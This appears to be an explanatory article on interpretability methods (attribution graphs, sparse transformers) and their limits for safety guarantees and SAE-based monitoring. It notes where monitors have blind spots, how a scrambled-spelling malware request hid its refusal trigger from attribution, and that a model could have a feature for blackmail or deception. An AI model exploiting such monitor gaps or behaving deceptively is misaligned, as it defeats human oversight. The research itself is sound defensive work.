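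**Freeze attention and normalisation.** The attention weights and the rescaling factors keep the values they had when the original model read the prompt. The input to each feature is then a plain sum,

h = Σ aₛ wₛ

where aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature and wₛ is the strength of the connection from it. The feature becomes active if h passes a threshold. Interactions between components arise in attention, in MLP layers and in normalisation, so the method has now frozen two of their three sources and replaced the third.

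The graph can therefore show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why an attention head moved it there. Sometimes this leaves out the whole explanation. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reads "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" using induction heads, which find the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" makes the prediction "Sally" more likely. When the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph leaves out how the model recognised B as the right option.

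The threshold can hide an interaction too. Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" needs an input of at least 5 to activate, and receives 3 from Texas features and 3 from capital features. The graph attributes half of the input to each group, although removing either would switch the feature off.

Without corrections, errors build up from layer to layer. In a smaller, 18-layer model, running the transcoder in place of all the MLPs gave the same top prediction as the original on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts that the model answered wrongly or with high confidence. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add a correction to each layer that makes its output exactly match the original's on the prompt under study. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect later features but have no inputs of their own.

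The corrections force a perfect match with the original model, but the interactions that produced the errors remain invisible. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what triggered the refusal.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so an algorithm prunes it, keeping the nodes and connections that most influence the answer. Ameisen and colleagues measure what is lost with a completeness score, which estimates how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features in the graph instead of from errors or pruned nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, the scores were:

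| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

This is a trade-off curve for a single answer. Going from 27 nodes to 55 adds 0.12 to the score, while going from 137 to 236 adds only 0.04. Pruning removes many weak influences, which could matter if they add up. The graph never included features that other features had switched off, even when their inactivity is the reason for the answer. For example, Haiku suppresses its "can't answer" features when given a familiar name.

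Researchers group the remaining features with similar meanings by hand and label each group. This hides differences within a group. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, so a label like "say 'during'" covers many narrower features.

The finished Dallas graph has a path from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" together to Austin. It also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to both reason in two steps and use a shortcut.

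### Testing the graph on the real model

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Haiku uses a representation of the state on this prompt, since swapping the state features would not change the answer to Sacramento if Haiku used only a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

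The finer details are less reliable. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the replacement model and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects agreed fairly well, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be perfect agreement), but the discrepancies grew considerably from layer to layer. Experiments like the one on Dallas are also a fairly coarse test, because they change whole groups of features at once, usually at the layer where the effect is largest.

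Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs give satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and they say that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method can still show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is, because the prompts on which the method works may not be typical. Other researchers can check the results on more models, since several groups have re-implemented the method for open ones, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features.

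### Putting attention back

Attention was the most obvious gap to fill. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so if each is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. Harish Kamath and colleagues used this in 2025 to trace why a head attends where it does. The resulting account is much longer. With 235 features active at each of two positions, one attention score in one head involves 55,225 pairs.

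The computation is often spread over several attention heads as well. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) judge that Kamath and colleagues made progress, but that this spread usually keeps their results from amounting to simple attention circuits.

Another approach is to replace the attention layers with sparse, readable substitutes too, as *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) does for a model that plays chess. The substitutes explain more than 60% of the variation in every layer's output, but they do worse in the middle layers, particularly for attention. Including attention in this way recovers interactions that the original graphs left out, but it adds a new source of error.

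### Training networks that are easier to divide

Instead of simplifying a finished network, researchers can limit how much its parts interact in the first place. The oldest models of this kind are additive:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

In an additive model, each input has its own curve, which a person can read separately. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, note that such models still compete with neural networks on tabular data, especially small tables. Where inputs interact, the model needs extra terms, each of which makes it harder to read. How much accuracy a readable model gives up therefore depends on the task, and a purely additive model would do very badly on language.

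Leo Gao and colleagues looked for something in between by training transformers in which almost all the weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one in a thousand weights were nonzero.

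Researchers trained sparse models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average value. The sparse models' circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. The circuits were also necessary, since removing them while leaving the rest of the network intact badly hurt performance on the task.

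The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. An early MLP layer computes two values, one that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second value to the end of the text, where it selects the matching closing mark.

Another circuit shows how useful such an account can be. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in ten tokens gives 0.2, and a flat list with one gives 0.1, so the model gets both right. But a nested list with two open brackets in 40 tokens gives 0.05, so the model treats it as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted that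 the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding requires this kind of prediction about new inputs, and few explanations of language models have made one so clearly.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making a model sparser at a given size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The explanations are also incomplete. The account of bracket counting leaves out some attention channels and 48 neurons, which together have another 1,217 connections to the network.

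Sparse training lets researchers explain more of the actual network, but that network is weaker than the ones people use or needs far more compute. To connect the two kinds of network, Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. These are only two cases in four-layer models, so it is still unknown whether bridges can explain a large model.

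A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. This is encouraging for Olah's plan of understanding the neurons first and then the weights that connect them, although the result applies to small models built for the purpose.

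### Danger in the remainder

The part of a network that an account leaves out matters most when people want a guarantee. Testing a model shows only what it does on the inputs tested. Some researchers hoped that decomposing a model could show what it would do on every input, an idea sometimes called enumerative safety. For instance, if they could list every feature in a model and none was related to deceiving people, they could conclude that the model would not deceive anyone on any input.

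The argument holds only if the list is complete, and no existing list is complete. Rare features are especially easy to miss, because SAEs are trained to reconstruct well on average. If a feature matters for one token in a million, and leaving it out raises the loss on that token by 10, the average loss rises by 0.00001. An SAE that adds 0.08 to the loss, the best result among Delisle and Tan's nine models, could be missing 8,000 such features. The disguised request for malware suggests that the gaps may be largest on strange inputs, which are the ones an attacker would choose.

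The argument also works only if every danger has its own feature, but a danger may lie in a combination of features. A fraudulent email posing as a bank's might draw on features for formal business language, urgency and links to websites, all of which are common in honest emails. With 30 million features there are about 450 trillion pairs, too many for anyone to review in advance. When 235 features are active on a token, the roughly 27,500 pairs are few enough to check, but checking them reveals nothing about text the model hasn't read yet.

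An incomplete list of features can still help researchers find dangers. If they discover a feature that makes a model blackmail someone, that finding matters even if the list is missing millions of other features. Failing to find such a feature is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, and Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

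### Monitoring with a partial account

Defenders of partial accounts reply that safety doesn't always require a guarantee. A monitor only needs a signal in the activations that is usually present when the model misbehaves and usually absent otherwise, so its designers don't need to know what the rest of the network is doing. Suppose 100 conversations in a million involve serious misuse, and a monitor flags 90% of these and 0.1% of the rest. Reviewers then have about 1,090 conversations to read and will find 90 of the 100 cases.

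Anthropic already uses SAE features in roughly this way. Its researchers identify features active in a worrying transcript and then use them as probes to monitor other transcripts. But even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many about grammar or particular words, so researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training an SAE on them. In one test, a model wrongly said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, whereas the strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

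The averaged features lose detail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked out the right turn from ten 74% of the time using averaged features and 95% using ordinary ones. But it preferred the averaged features as a full description of the turn 77% of the time. Which is better depends on whether a reviewer needs the exact words or the general character of the exchange.

The reply is convincing for kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already have examples of, but they can measure a monitor's miss rate only on cases they know about. They also can't assume that a second monitor will catch what the first one misses. If two monitors each miss 10% of cases independently, together they miss 1%. If both rely on the same SAE and the signal lies in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, together they still miss 10%. Checks that don't use the SAE, such as reading the model's output or testing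 its behaviour, are more likely to fail on different cases.

A monitor could also make some use of the remainder without explaining it. The error nodes in the malware example did not reveal how the model recognised the request, but their number showed that something unusual was happening. Flagging prompts with unusually large errors would probably produce many false alarms, since plenty of strange text is harmless, and would miss dangerous combinations of ordinary features.

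Gao and colleagues suggest using partial accounts more ambitiously, by training a bridged sparse model only on an important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. They think this could help developers make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This would take less work than explaining the whole model, but the argument would hold only for situations similar to those in the sparse model's training data.
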